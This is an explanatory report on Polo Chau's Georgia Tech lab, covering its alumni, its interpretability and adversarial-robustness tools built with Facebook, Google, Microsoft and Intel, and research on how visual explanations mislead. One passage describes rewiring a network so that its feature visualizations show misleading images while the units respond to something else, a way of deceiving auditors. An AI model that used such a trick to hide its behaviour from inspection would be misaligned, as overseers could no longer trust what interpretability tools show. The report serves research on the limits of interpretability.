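# Polo Chau's influence: his students, his work with technology companies, and the criticism of visual interpretability

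## Who is Polo Chau, and where have his students gone?

Duen Horng "Polo" Chau is a professor in the School of Computational Science and Engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta. He leads the Polo Club of Data Science, a research group that builds tools for looking inside machine-learning models. Many of the tools are for visual interpretability, which uses pictures, usually interactive ones, to try to make a model's inner workings understandable. The group also studies how such models fail when someone tries to fool them.

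Chau came to computing through design. In April 2022 he told Georgia Tech's interview series *Faces of Research* that he grew up making posters and websites for fun. He discovered human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, only as he was finishing his first degree in Hong Kong. He took a master's in it at Carnegie Mellon University and then a doctorate in machine learning, which he completed in 2012. The title of his thesis, *Data Mining Meets HCI: Making Sense of Large Graphs*, also describes much of his later work. A graph in this sense is a network, such as the buyers and sellers on an auction site, or computers and the files on them. Only software can search billions of links, but people can often tell which of the patterns it finds are worth examining. One early system, Polonium, searched 37 billion links between machines and files for malicious software.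 Chau reports on his homepage that the security company Symantec deployed it and that it protects 120 million people.

Georgia Tech hired Chau in August 2012 and made him a full professor in 2024. In September 2026 his dean announced in Georgia Tech's *Dean's Dispatch* (2026) that he was succeeding Edmond Chow as associate chair of the school.

Chau has described the lab's aim in much the same way for years. He told Georgia Tech that the group makes "scalable, interactive, and interpretable tools that amplify a human's ability to understand" very large datasets and machine-learning models. Because the aim is to help people understand, the only real test of a tool is to watch people use it. A tool could be fast, attractive and popular and still leave its users with the wrong idea of the model.

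### What the pictures show

A program that sorts photographs under labels such as "dog", "cat" and "bus" receives each photograph as a long list of numbers, x, which give the colour of each pixel. The numbers pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights that the program learned in training, adds up the results and outputs a single number, called the unit's *activation* for that photograph. The last layer has one unit per label, and the program outputs the label whose unit has the highest activation.

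Suppose a unit halfway through the network activates strongly for most dogs and weakly for buses. One could print its activations for ten thousand photographs and still not know what it responds to. It might be fur, floppy ears, or the lawns where people tend to photograph their dogs.

A *saliency map* is an image that highlights the parts of a single input, such as a photograph, that are said to have mattered most to the program's output. In a simple version, the researcher takes the program's score for "dog", S(x), and calculates the size of the derivative ∂S/∂xᵢ for each pixel, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Pixels with large values appear bright. It is reassuring if the dog's ears are bright, but if the lawn is bright, the classifier may have learned to recognise lawns.

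*Feature visualization* starts from random noise instead of a photograph. The researcher picks a unit and calculates how to change every pixel so that the unit's activation a(x) rises slightly. After some hundreds of these changes, the image makes the unit respond very strongly. Usually the researcher maximises a(x) − λR(x), where R penalises images that look like static and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The final image might show swirls of fur and something like an ear. This shows that the image excites the unit. When people conclude from it that the unit is an ear detector, they are guessing.

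The same calculus can be used to create an *adversarial example*, an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that the program gets it wrong. The attacker looks for a small change δ to an image x, with no pixel moving by more than a tiny amount ε, such that the program labels x as "dog" and x + δ as "bus", even though a person sees the same dog in both.

The calculations used to visually explain a neural network are similar to those used to attack one, which is probably part of why Chau's lab works on both. The lab's system Bluff combines the two by visualizing how an attack exploits the features a network has learned.

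### Four doctoral students

**Minsuk Kahng** finished his doctorate in 2019. At the time, he said in Georgia Tech's *Graduates Pursue Careers in Academia with Tenure-track Positions* that he had realised early on how much people would need to explain what machine-learning models do, and had kept working on that problem. His main projects in the lab were ActiVis, for engineers at Facebook, and GAN Lab, a teaching tool made with Google. He had doctoral fellowships from Google and the US National Science Foundation, and Google Research's *Minsuk Kahng* also lists a dissertation award from Georgia Tech.

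He has moved more than any of the others. He was first an assistant professor at Oregon State University, then joined Google's People + AI Research team. In 2025 he left Google DeepMind to become an assistant professor at Yonsei University in South Korea. The lab's alumni page still listed him at Google in January 2026.

Minsuk Kahng, now at Yonsei University, led the work on LLM Comparator at Google, with nine co-authors. To find out whether a change to a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind a chatbot, has improved its answers, an engineer can give the old and new versions the same prompts and have something, often another model, score each pair of answers. LLM Comparator displays the pairs and scores so that the engineer can see where one version does better and look for a reason. At Yonsei, Kahng and Minjae Lee have published *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2026), on growing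 a set of test cases alongside the instructions given to a model. This is recognisably Chau's programme, in which a person uses an interactive display to make sense of a model, but LLM Comparator shows a model's outputs rather than its activations, which ActiVis shows.

**Fred Hohman** finished his thesis, *Interactive Scalable Interfaces for Machine Learning Interpretability*, in December 2020, with Chau as advisor and Alex Endert, also of Georgia Tech, as co-advisor. It is about how to scale explanations up to complex modern models and how best to communicate them to people. His best-known projects as a student are Summit, which summarises what a large image classifier has learned, and Gamut, a study of how data scientists read model explanations. The thesis won the 2022 Outstanding Dissertation Award of SIGCHI, the international association of HCI researchers.

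His interests had begun to broaden before he left. In *Understanding and Visualizing Data Iteration in Machine Learning*, a project with Apple, Hohman, Wongsuphasawat and colleagues interviewed 23 people who build machine-learning systems and found that they often improve a model by adding examples or labels to its data rather than by changing the model itself. Most visualization tools of the time focused only on the model. The team's prototype, Chameleon, let users see how successive versions of a dataset affected performance.

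Hohman then joined Apple, where the Polo Club of Data Science listed him as a research scientist in January 2026. One of his projects there is Embedding Atlas. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to an item, such as a sentence or photograph, so that similar items get similar lists. Reducing the lists to two dimensions turns a million documents into a map with visible clusters. Ren, Hohman and colleagues argue in *Embedding Atlas* that people run into "friction" with such maps because loading the data is tedious, the tools struggle with large collections, and the map is separate from the rest of an analyst's work. Part of their solution is to offer the tool in several forms. InfoQ (2025) reported that it runs from the command line, inside the notebooks that data scientists use, or as a component in a web page.

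Of the four, Hohman has the job most clearly connected to his work in the lab. *WizMap* (Wang, Hohman and Chau, 2023) presented a browser tool for exploring large embeddings two years before Embedding Atlas came out. Hohman, a former student then at Apple, was therefore already working on the same problem with Chau and Wang, who was still a student.

**Nilaksh Das** worked mostly on attacking and defending AI systems. The three verbs in the title of Das's thesis, *Understanding, Fortifying and Democratizing AI Security* (dated 2022 in the bibliography dblp), match the projects quite well. Bluff, which Das led jointly with Haekyu Park, was for understanding attacks. SHIELD, made with Intel, defended against them by compressing images to remove adversarial noise, and was runner-up for the audience award at KDD, a large data-mining conference, in 2018. ADAGIO let people try out attacks and defences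 on audio.

Das's work on audio led to the next job. While still a student, Das published with Amazon's speech researchers on recognising accented speech and unfamiliar names, and in January 2026 the Polo Club of Data Science listed Das as an applied scientist at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud-computing arm. *Mask The Bias*, a 2023 paper from Das's time there, deals with speech recognisers that learn the phrasing of their training material and then make mistakes in a new subject area. Its method estimates that bias so that the system can correct for it. The homepage *Nilaksh Das* also lists a later paper on using language models to recognise and translate speech. Neither paper is about visualising models or adversarial attacks. Judging by these papers, Das took a specialism in audio from the lab more than its research programme, though people at cloud companies do plenty of security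 work that is never published.

**Zijie Jay Wang** defended his thesis in July 2024 and joined OpenAI as a safety researcher the following month. The thesis combined visual explanations with what he calls interactive guidance, tools that let people act on what the explanations reveal. Georgia Tech's *Thesis on Human-Centered AI Earns Honors from International Computing Organization* lists five projects as the core of the thesis. CNN Explainer teaches beginners how an image classifier works. More than 436,000 visitors had used it by 2025, though that figure doesn't measure how much they learned. DiffusionDB is a large dataset for studying generative AI. GAM Changer, made with Microsoft Research, lets experts such as doctors edit a model, and GAM Coach shows a rejected loan applicant what would have to change for the model to approve the loan. Farsight warns developers, as they write a prompt,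 about harms their application might cause.

The honours included fellowships from Apple and J.P. Morgan, a place on the Forbes 30 Under 30 list in science, and one of the five SIGCHI dissertation awards given in 2025. Hohman had won the same award three years earlier. Two awards in four years for one advisor's students is the best outside evidence of quality in this record, since the judges have no stake in Georgia Tech.

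Wang's work since then is harder to judge. His GitHub profile, as indexed by ecosyste.ms, still listed the OpenAI job in February 2026, but on his homepage, *Zijie Jay Wang*, he names no system he has built there. The tool he has released under his own name is RecRec, which he announced in February 2025. It searches the citations to a researcher's papers for people who might write a recommendation letter. Its interface is neatly designed, but it has nothing to do with interpretability. His connection to the lab's line of work is through the papers he still writes with it. A safety job at OpenAI might well draw on his thesis, but his job title alone does not show that it does.

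### Other alumni

Shang-Tse Chen finished in 2019 under Chau and Nina Balcan with a thesis on AI and security, and now works at National Taiwan University. The Polo Club's alumni page lists him as an assistant professor, but by August 2026 he was an associate professor and associate chair of his department, and led its AI Security Lab. He continues the adversarial half of Chau's research programme more directly than any of the other former students discussed here. One of his 2025 papers is on certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that altering an input by less than a given amount cannot change a model's answer.

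Haekyu Park kept to visual interpretability as a student. UT Austin's *Haekyu Park* highlights her NeuroCartography, a system for interpreting the concepts a network has learned. In January 2026 the lab listed her as a machine-learning engineer at Stripe, the payments company. Seongmin Lee, the most recent to finish, defended *Visual and Algorithmic Explanations to Fortify AI Safety* on May 18, 2026, according to Georgia Tech's *CSE Biweekly Roundup* (2026). She had led work on Diffusion Explainer, which shows beginners how a program turns a text prompt into an image.

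The lab also lists Acar Tamersoy and Scott Freitas at Microsoft, Robert Pienta at Intuit and Chad Stolper at Google. Together with Park, Chen and the four above, they make ten doctoral alumni, eight in companies and two in universities. In 2019 Chau was delighted that two of his students had become professors in a single season. The later influence of those who went into industry is difficult to trace because companies publish only some of what their researchers do.

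### How the lab trains people

Undergraduates in the group do research and co-author papers. Grace Kim is second author of Transformer Explainer, an interactive introduction to the type of model behind chatbots, and a co-author of the lab's 2025 survey on interpretation and safety. In April 2026 she won a National Science Foundation graduate fellowship. Aishwarya Chakravarthy, another undergraduate, is third author of LLM Attributor, which traces a language model's output to its training data. In 2023, Georgia Tech gave Chau its senior faculty award for mentoring undergraduate researchers.

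Company internships matter a great deal for doctoral students because they provide a research problem, a paper, a thesis examiner and, presumably, a reference when the student looks for work. In the summer of 2017, Chen interned at Intel Labs under Cory Cornelius and Jason Martin. There he developed ShapeShifter, a physical attack on programs that detect objects in street scenes. Cornelius, Martin and Chau co-wrote the paper with him, and Cornelius later sat on his thesis committee. Wang followed a similar route through Microsoft Research, where Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Rich Caruana wrote GAM Changer and GAM Coach with him and then examined his thesis.

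Chau has deliberately cultivated ties with technology companies. He gave Georgia Tech undergraduates a talk called "10 Lessons Learned from Working with Tech Companies" in 2016 and 2017, and he held two university posts in industry relations from 2019 to July 2025. Mansi Phute, a current student, spent the summer of 2026 at IBM working on the security of AI agents that communicate with one another. She told Georgia Tech (2026) that companies have computing resources that universities find hard to match, and that knowing what industry wants can help academics frame their research. She meant this as a benefit, but it also gives companies some say in which questions the lab takes up.

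Some alumni still publish with the group. Kahng and Wang, by then at Google and OpenAI, co-authored LLM Attributor in 2025 and the 2026 paper about Transformer Explainer. The first author of each paper was a student in the lab. A new doctoral student can therefore work with people who had the same training and now know how a large company operates.

It is unclear how much of the alumni's success is due to Chau. Kahng said in 2019 that his doctorate would not have been possible without Chau, and Wang thanked him in similar terms, but new graduates tend to thank their advisors, and both were speaking to the university's press office. The students were also strong candidates. Georgia Tech's *Duen Horng (Polo) Chau* lists fellowships they won from Google, Apple, IBM, JPMorgan, NASA and the National Science Foundation, and people who win those often do well anywhere. The co-authored papers are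 firmer evidence, because alumni don't have to keep working with a former advisor.

### The course

Chau also has influence through Data and Visual Analytics, a class he has taught at Georgia Tech since 2013. Chau says more than 1,000 students have enrolled in each recent semester. Chen, who gave guest lectures in the class, recorded only 273 students in autumn 2017, 200 in spring 2018 and 245 in autumn 2018. Part of the apparent growth may come from a difference in counting, since Georgia Tech also teaches analytics online and Chen's figures may cover only the students on campus.

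Even so, the course now enrols roughly a thousand students a semester, about a hundred for each of those ten doctoral alumni. These students have far less contact with Chau's ideas, and enrolment figures don't show how they later used them. The course and the lab support each other. The Polo Club of Data Science says that more than 6,000 students have used Argo Lite, its browser tool for exploring networks. The lab also built VisGrader to mark the interactive charts that such a large class produces, and published it as research in 2023.

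## What did the lab make with Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Intel?

Chau's lab has built tools with researchers at all four companies, and each company contributed something a university would have struggled to get alone. Facebook gave the lab access to its engineers and the models they were working on. Google had a new way to train neural networks inside a web browser. Microsoft had a widely used library for building interpretable models, and Intel had security researchers and chips that compress images quickly. Tests of the resulting systems ranged from three one-hour sessions to a retest that undid most of the original result.

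### Facebook: ActiVis

Minsuk Kahng started the ActiVis project in April 2016 and worked on it while at Facebook, with Chau and two Facebook employees, Pierre Andrews and Aditya Kalro. They held design sessions with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists to learn how people at the company investigated their models. *ActiVis* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) describes two common habits. Some people kept a collection of familiar examples and followed each one through the model. Others divided the data into groups, such as articles on one topic, and compared how the model handled them. Checking examples one by one is slow, but looking only at groups can hide the example that explains a mistake.

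ActiVis puts examples and groups in the same table. Each column is a unit in the network, each row is a single example or a group, and a darker circle means a higher activation. For a group, the circle shows the average. If aᵢⱼ is the activation of unit j for example i, and group g contains n examples, the value is

(1/n) × Σ aᵢⱼ, summed over the examples i in g.

A group of two questions that produce activations of 0.9 and 0.5 in a unit therefore has a value of 0.7 for that unit. Computing these averages takes about as long as running the model on test data, so the method could handle very large datasets. The team tried it on one with 5 million training examples.

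Because each circle shows an average, a unit that outputs 1 for half of a group and 0 for the other half gets the same circle as a unit that always outputs 0.5. During the design work, some Facebook researchers warned that summary statistics could mislead in ways like this, so the team added a two-dimensional map that places examples with similar activations close together.

Kahng and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a public collection of 5,500 questions that a model has to sort into six types. Their imagined user, Susan, notices that the model mistakes many questions about numbers for requests for a description. Many of these begin with "What is", such as "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" She groups all the questions that start this way, sees no clear pattern in the group's row, and concludes that the model may not have learned to tell them apart. The example is persuasive, but Kahng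 and colleagues wrote it to show what the tool could do.

Kahng and colleagues watched three Facebook engineers and data scientists use ActiVis on their own text models for an hour each. One noticed that some units never activated and that texts with little in common sometimes produced very similar activations, so she decided to change the training settings. Another found that words he had expected to matter drew little response from his model. The researchers do not report whether either discovery led to a better model. They also had no comparison group, so the sessions cannot show that ActiVis worked better than the participants' existing methods.

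Facebook deployed ActiVis on FBLearner Flow, its internal platform for training models. Developers added three function calls to a model's code and got a link to ActiVis when training finished. In September 2018, Georgia Tech still described it as deployed. On his homepage, Chau calls it "deployed on Meta's ML platform used by 25% engineers". The 25% is the share of engineers who used the platform, not ActiVis. Kahng and colleagues give no usage figure for ActiVis itself, and when they published, they had only planned their long-term study of its effect on Facebook's work.

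### Google: GAN Lab

Kahng's next large project, GAN Lab, was for beginners. He and Chau built it with Nikhil Thorat, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg of Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups at the time. It explains generative adversarial networks (GANs), then a leading method for making realistic synthetic images.

A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator, G, turns random numbers z into a fake sample G(z). The discriminator, D, takes any sample x and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is real. One step of training adjusts the discriminator so that D(x) rises for real samples and D(G(z)) falls for fakes. The next step adjusts the generator so that D(G(z)) rises. The two networks are usually compared to a counterfeiter and the police, who each improve in response to the other. Diagrams of GANs convey this process badly because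 they are static.

*GAN Lab* (Kahng, Thorat and colleagues, 2018) uses points on a flat surface as samples instead of images. The learner chooses a pattern, such as a ring, or draws a new one, and it appears as green dots. The generator's fakes are purple dots. The background is green where the discriminator currently rates samples as real and purple where it rates them as fake. When the learner presses play, the purple dots drift towards the green ones.

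The learner can also train one network at a time. If only the generator trains, the purple dots move towards the real samples and then past them into the green part of the background. The generator has no access to the real samples, only to the discriminator's scores. If only the discriminator trains, the dots stay where they are and the background changes. Alternating between the two brings the patterns together. On harder patterns, all the purple dots may shrink to a single point, a well-known failure called mode collapse.

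All of this runs on the learner's own computer using TensorFlow.js, a Google library that had Thorat as a lead developer. Training on a server would have required expensive hardware and limited how many people could use it at once.

The main simplification is that the data are points on a flat surface, each with two coordinates, while even a small photograph has thousands of pixel values. Kahng and colleagues expected the general lessons about training to carry over to images, but said it was an open question whether particular behaviours, including mode collapse, would appear in the same way.

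More than 130,000 people had tried GAN Lab by July 2020. In that year's *How Does Visualization Help People Learn Deep Learning?*, Kahng and Chau studied how people used it. They first watched six students explore it freely after a ten-minute introduction. On a seven-point scale, the students gave GAN Lab 6.5 for helping them understand what a GAN consists of and 5.5, its lowest score, for helping them understand what the generator does. Five of the six were doctoral students who had already taken a deep learning course, so they were quite different from the non-experts the team had designed it for. The participants who knew less about GANs needed more guidance, and some were unsure what to try.

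Kahng and Chau also analysed 20 weeks of records from the public website in 2019. Of the 6,828 users who clicked on something, the analysis covers the 1,239 (18%) who clicked at least 25 times. Among these, 88% trained a GAN on another of the ready-made patterns and 56% drew their own. Only 22% trained one network while freezing the other, which is probably the most instructive thing a beginner can do with the tool. The rates were presumably lower among users who clicked fewer than 25 times.

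Neither study tested what people knew before and after using GAN Lab. Kahng and Chau acknowledge that they had no good measure of understanding. Researchers who study simpler algorithms can ask students to predict the next step, but that is harder with a model whose training involves chance. Among other things, they suggested testing whether learners could go on to build a working GAN. The two studies are good evidence that people enjoyed and explored the tool, but weak evidence that they learned from it.

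### Microsoft: GAM Changer

An engineer who found a fault with ActiVis still had to retrain the model and hope that the fault went away. A generalized additive model (GAM) allows a more direct repair, because its prediction is a sum of separate curves, one for each input feature. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ).

Here β₀ is a constant and each f converts one feature, such as a patient's age, into a score. Anyone can plot f₁ to see how age affects the prediction, or edit f₁ without changing the other curves.

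Zijie Jay Wang and Alex Kale, interns at Microsoft Research, built GAM Changer with colleagues to make such changes easy, and described it in *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022). The team included two doctors from NYU Langone Health and Rich Caruana of Microsoft, who had worked with Fred Hohman on Gamut. One of their examples is a model that Caruana and others had trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, probably because they had received earlier and more intensive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might deny those patients the care that had kept them alive.

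In an invented example, β₀ is −2.0, a patient's age adds 0.5, the other features add 0.3 and asthma subtracts 0.4. The total is −1.6, a risk of about 17%. If an editor sets the asthma score to zero, the total rises to −1.2 and the risk to about 23%. A hospital that admits everyone above 20% would now admit this patient.

In GAM Changer, users can select part of a curve and drag it, smooth it, make it rise steadily or set it to zero. The program immediately recalculates the model's accuracy, either for everyone or for a subgroup such as women. It also shows how the people affected by an edit differ from the rest, and keeps a history so users can undo changes.

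A machine-learning researcher edited the pneumonia model on a video call while a doctor advised. They removed the effect of asthma and replaced a sudden jump in risk between ages 86 and 87 with a gradual rise from age 81. The model also gave patients over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger, so they raised it to match the risk of slightly younger patients. This last edit lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. Among the 28 people it affected in the sample, it turned two correct predictions of survival into false alarms.

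Another doctor edited a model, trained on the records of 26,564 children, that predicted who should be treated for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor flattened a dip in risk at temperatures between 103 and 104°F, because a child with a high fever might look healthier than they were. The doctor also raised the risk for very low blood pressure, even though many of those readings were probably errors. For sepsis, the doctor preferred false alarms to missed cases. Wang and colleagues note that a doctor might make the opposite choice for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

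It is hard to tell whether edits like these improve a model. Accuracy on old records is a poor guide, because asthma is associated with survival in those records as a result of hospitals treating asthmatic patients early. A bad edit can also leave overall accuracy almost unchanged if it affects few people. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that an edited model should be judged by how it performs in use. They planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor it there, but their paper contains no results from patients.

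They tested the tool with seven data scientists, who all gave it the top score for enjoyment. The participants had answered an advertisement on a GAM library's web page, so they were probably inclined to like it. Their disagreements about a loan model are more informative. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower score than applicants with a little more. Five participants thought this made sense, since people without debt may have little experience of repaying loans. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway, one to make the trend consistent and the other because they thought the model should not penalise people for having no debt. Another participant wanted to ask finance experts first, and another kept the trend but smoothed out its bumps.

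Competent people can look at the same curve, agree about what it means and still edit it differently. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Wang and colleagues accept that their safeguards cannot stop a user from deliberately adding bias or manipulating predictions, but an auditor can use the edit history to see what changed.

### Intel: SHIELD

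SHIELD defends against adversarial examples with JPEG compression, the ordinary method for making image files smaller. JPEG discards fine detail that people barely notice, and adversarial noise often consists of such detail. SHIELD divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and compresses each at a strength chosen at random from four levels. Four networks, each trained on images compressed at one of those levels, then vote on the label. The random choices are meant to make it harder for an attacker to predict how compression will affect the noise.

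In *SHIELD*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) from Georgia Tech and Intel tested the defence of that name on 50,000 photographs. The undefended network labelled 75.6% of them correctly, but only 9.8% after an attack called DeepFool. SHIELD raised accuracy to 71.9%, recovering 94% of the lost accuracy. The abstract also gives a figure of 98%, which is for plain JPEG compression. That did slightly better than SHIELD against the subtlest attacks. SHIELD did better than JPEG compression against cruder attacks that changed the image more, and recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy against one of them.

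Intel was interested partly in speed. A dedicated video component in its processors compressed the images up to 24 times faster than standard software, which suggested possible uses in self-driving cars. Das and colleagues report "multiple positive impacts" on Intel's research and product plans, but they do not name any product that included SHIELD.

In these tests the attacker did not know that SHIELD was in use. Das and colleagues discussed two published methods for getting around JPEG compression but tried neither. A year later, in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019) tested SHIELD against adaptive attacks, which take account of both the compression and the random choices. Cory Cornelius and two others were from Intel, and Das, Chen and Chau were from the lab. The attacks, on 1,000 photographs, also tried to make the network choose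 a specific wrong label, the one it had rated least likely.

| What the attacker knows | Labelled correctly | Given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3% | – |
| The type of network | 38.1% | 0% |
| The type of network and how SHIELD works | 21.4% | 0% |
| Everything, including the networks' weights | 1.7% | 64.3% |

Against a fully informed attacker, SHIELD labelled 17 of the 1,000 images correctly. The four networks were too alike because the lab had made them all by retraining one original. When the team trained each from scratch, the attacker's success rate in forcing a particular label fell from 64.3% to 48.9%, but accuracy rose only from 1.7% to 2.2%.

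Cornelius also found a flaw in the original experiment. The test code cropped each photograph to its centre, and the attacks had not allowed for this, so some of them failed because of the cropping rather than the random compression. Cornelius and colleagues found that the cropping had contributed significantly to SHIELD's reported strength. Their retest left it out and allowed larger changes to each image, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. An attacker who knows everything is also a severe test, because companies can keep a network's weights secret. Without the weights, the attacker in the retest could cause mistakes but could not choose which ones.

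Researchers now judge defences of this kind mainly by adaptive attacks, as Cornelius and colleagues urged. A defence that works only while attackers don't know about it will not last long, particularly if its developers have published the code. The lab and Intel both deserve credit for publishing such damaging results about their own system.

The partnership also produced attacks. Chen's *ShapeShifter* (2018) targeted the object detector Faster R-CNN. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes an altered stop sign that the detector confidently identified as a person.

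### Company money, and what outsiders can check

Companies have also funded the lab directly. Das and colleagues thank Intel, Google, Symantec, Yahoo! Labs, eBay, Amazon and LogicBlox for gifts, and the US National Science Foundation for grants. Chau lists a Google faculty award in 2015, Intel's Outstanding Researcher Award in 2019 and a Facebook faculty award in 2020, which he shared with Srijan Kumar. In 2023 he won a Google award for using generative AI to assess visualizations, which is a practical problem for him because he teaches a class of a thousand. He held his two industry relations posts, at Georgia Tech's Institute for Data Engineering and Science and its machine-learning centre, for almost six years, and part of his job was to build the kind of relationship with companies that his own lab benefited from.

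Because of this kind of support, the people who assessed these tools usually had a stake in them, though that does not make the research wrong. A Google fellowship helped to pay for Kahng's part in evaluating GAN Lab, which he had built with Google. The SHIELD retest shows that insiders can be tough on their own work. The retest did not damage relations, since Cornelius was still writing papers with the lab in 2023 and 2024.

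The lab released the code for GAN Lab, GAM Changer and SHIELD, so others can check them. Cornelius found the cropping flaw when his attacks failed against the public version of SHIELD but worked against another version. ActiVis, however, ran inside Facebook on private models and data, so outsiders cannot repeat the three engineers' sessions, count how many of their colleagues opened the tool, or find out whether it ever helped to fix a model that Facebook's customers used.

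## Can visual explanations mislead the people who use them?

Visual explanations can mislead in two ways. The picture may be wrong about the model, as when a saliency map highlights a dog's ears although the network didn't use them. Or the picture may be right and the person may draw the wrong conclusion from it. For example, a curve might correctly show that a model predicts higher incomes for people aged 38, and a user might conclude that people earn more at 38, when the cause is a mistake in the data. A better method could fix the first problem, but people could still misread an accurate picture.

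Most of the research on both problems concerns techniques that many groups use. Its targets are the techniques, not Chau's lab.

### Saliency maps of scrambled networks

For years, researchers judged saliency maps largely by whether they looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that does not rely on visual judgment. If a map barely changes when researchers scramble the network's weights, it cannot be showing what the network learned.

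The test starts with a trained network, a photograph of a bird and the saliency map for that photograph. The researcher replaces the weights in the network's last layer with random numbers, then does the same to each earlier layer in turn until nothing the network learned is left. After randomizing each layer, the researcher makes a new map, ranks its pixels by importance and measures how closely the ranking matches the original one.

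In a simple model such as f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient map is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂). Changing the weights from (3, 1) to (−1, 2) makes the same change to the map. A method that gave the same map for both models would not reflect the weights that determine their outputs.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained a copy of each network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. The copy got more than 95% of its training examples right but did no better than guessing on new ones. If the copy and the original network produce the same maps, the maps cannot show how images relate to labels. For example, if a network trained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses gave the same explanations as one trained on the correct diagnoses, those explanations could not be about the link between scan and diagnosis.

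The plain gradient map passed, and so did GradCAM, which highlights broad regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces a score back to the pixels, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and has no access to the network. People probably found such maps convincing because a neat outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the label "bird".

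Later work has made a failed test harder to interpret. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the photograph, still showed the bird after several layers had random weights, but the signs, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against the label, had become unrelated to the original ones. The method therefore passes if the test keeps the signs and fails if it ignores them. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) uses this to argue that a method can fail even when its explanations depend on the weights. The result also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), even Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label.

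A map that changes with the model's weights can pass a randomization test and still be wrong. Researchers still use the test because it takes little compute and catches gross failures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer kind of image classifier, and the reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes the result of at least one randomization test.

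### Feature visualizations of ordinary photographs

Feature visualization needs a different test because it is meant to show what a unit responds to in general, rather than its response to one photograph. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) first tried to make the method produce misleading images. They built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose feature visualization shows a doughnut.

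The trick depends on a small classifier, added to the network, that distinguishes photographs from synthesized images. The new unit copies the activation of an existing feather unit when the input is a photograph, and of a doughnut unit when it is synthesized. The classifier was right 99.49% of the time, so rewiring the whole last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The team could also make the units display the Mona Lisa. A company could in theory use this to deceive an auditor. Geirhos and colleagues thought that might rarely be plausible, and offered the trick mainly as proof that a unit's picture need not reflect its behaviour.

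They then looked for a similar gap in a network that nobody had tampered with, the image classifier Inception-V1. They synthesized an image for each unit in its last layer, where each unit stands for a known label. They fed these images back into the network and compared the resulting activations with those from real photographs. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs with the same label, and 0 means as similar as two with different labels. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the synthesized images scored close to 0, meaning the network responded to a synthesized cat and a real cat about as differently as to a cat and a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

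A network's early layers detect colour and texture, so they would be expected to respond differently to a psychedelic image of a cat and a photograph of a real one. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but they found that the mismatch continued into layers that other researchers had described as detecting parts of objects. The result is worrying, although it comes from the last-layer units of one network.

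Geirhos and colleagues also make a more general mathematical argument. At best, a feature visualization shows where a unit's activation peaks, and little can be inferred about the rest of a function from its peak. Suppose a unit's activation runs from 0 to 1. Someone who knows exactly which image produces each extreme can guess 0.5 for any new photograph and be wrong by at most 0.5. They prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because another unit could share both extremes and behave quite differently in between. A smaller error can be guaranteed only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with one input.

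This is a worst case, so it does not show how often feature visualizations mislead people in practice. Geirhos and colleagues still think the visualizations are useful for exploring a network, but not for confirming a theory about it, and recommend viewing them alongside real images.

Of the lab's tools, Summit depends most clearly on feature visualizations, which it uses to represent the units in its diagrams of a network. It also shows patches of real photographs that activate each unit, so it already follows part of that advice. A user who sees ears in both kinds of picture can reasonably hypothesize that the unit responds to ears, but would still need to test this. ActiVis, GAN Lab and GAM Changer don't have this problem, because ActiVis shows activations for real data, GAN Lab shows moving points, and GAM Changer shows a model's own curves.

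### Accurate charts, wrong conclusions

The curves of a generalized additive model (GAM) are a good way to study how people misread visual explanations. The curves fully describe the model, so any mistake about what it does comes from the reader's interpretation.

While he was Chau's student, Fred Hohman built Gamut, an interactive display of GAMs, with three researchers at Microsoft and one at the University of California, Berkeley. Chau's lab lists it among its projects, though the paper thanks him and doesn't list him as an author. *Gamut* (Hohman, Head and colleagues, 2019) used the display to study how data scientists make sense of a model. The display shows the model's curves, a breakdown of individual predictions, and a table of the data. In the paper's example, a model values two houses at similar prices, $190,606 and $188,620. The first house's quality rating adds $22,295 and the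 second's subtracts $14,340, so other features must offset most of that difference.

Twelve data scientists at a large technology company each spent an hour and a half using Gamut to explore two models and answer about ten questions on each. All of them answered the questions successfully and wanted to use the tool on their own data. One participant noticed that the many small contributions at the end of a prediction's breakdown could add up to a lot, so looking only at the top few features would have been a mistake. Others at first mistook the breakdown of a single prediction for a description of the whole model.

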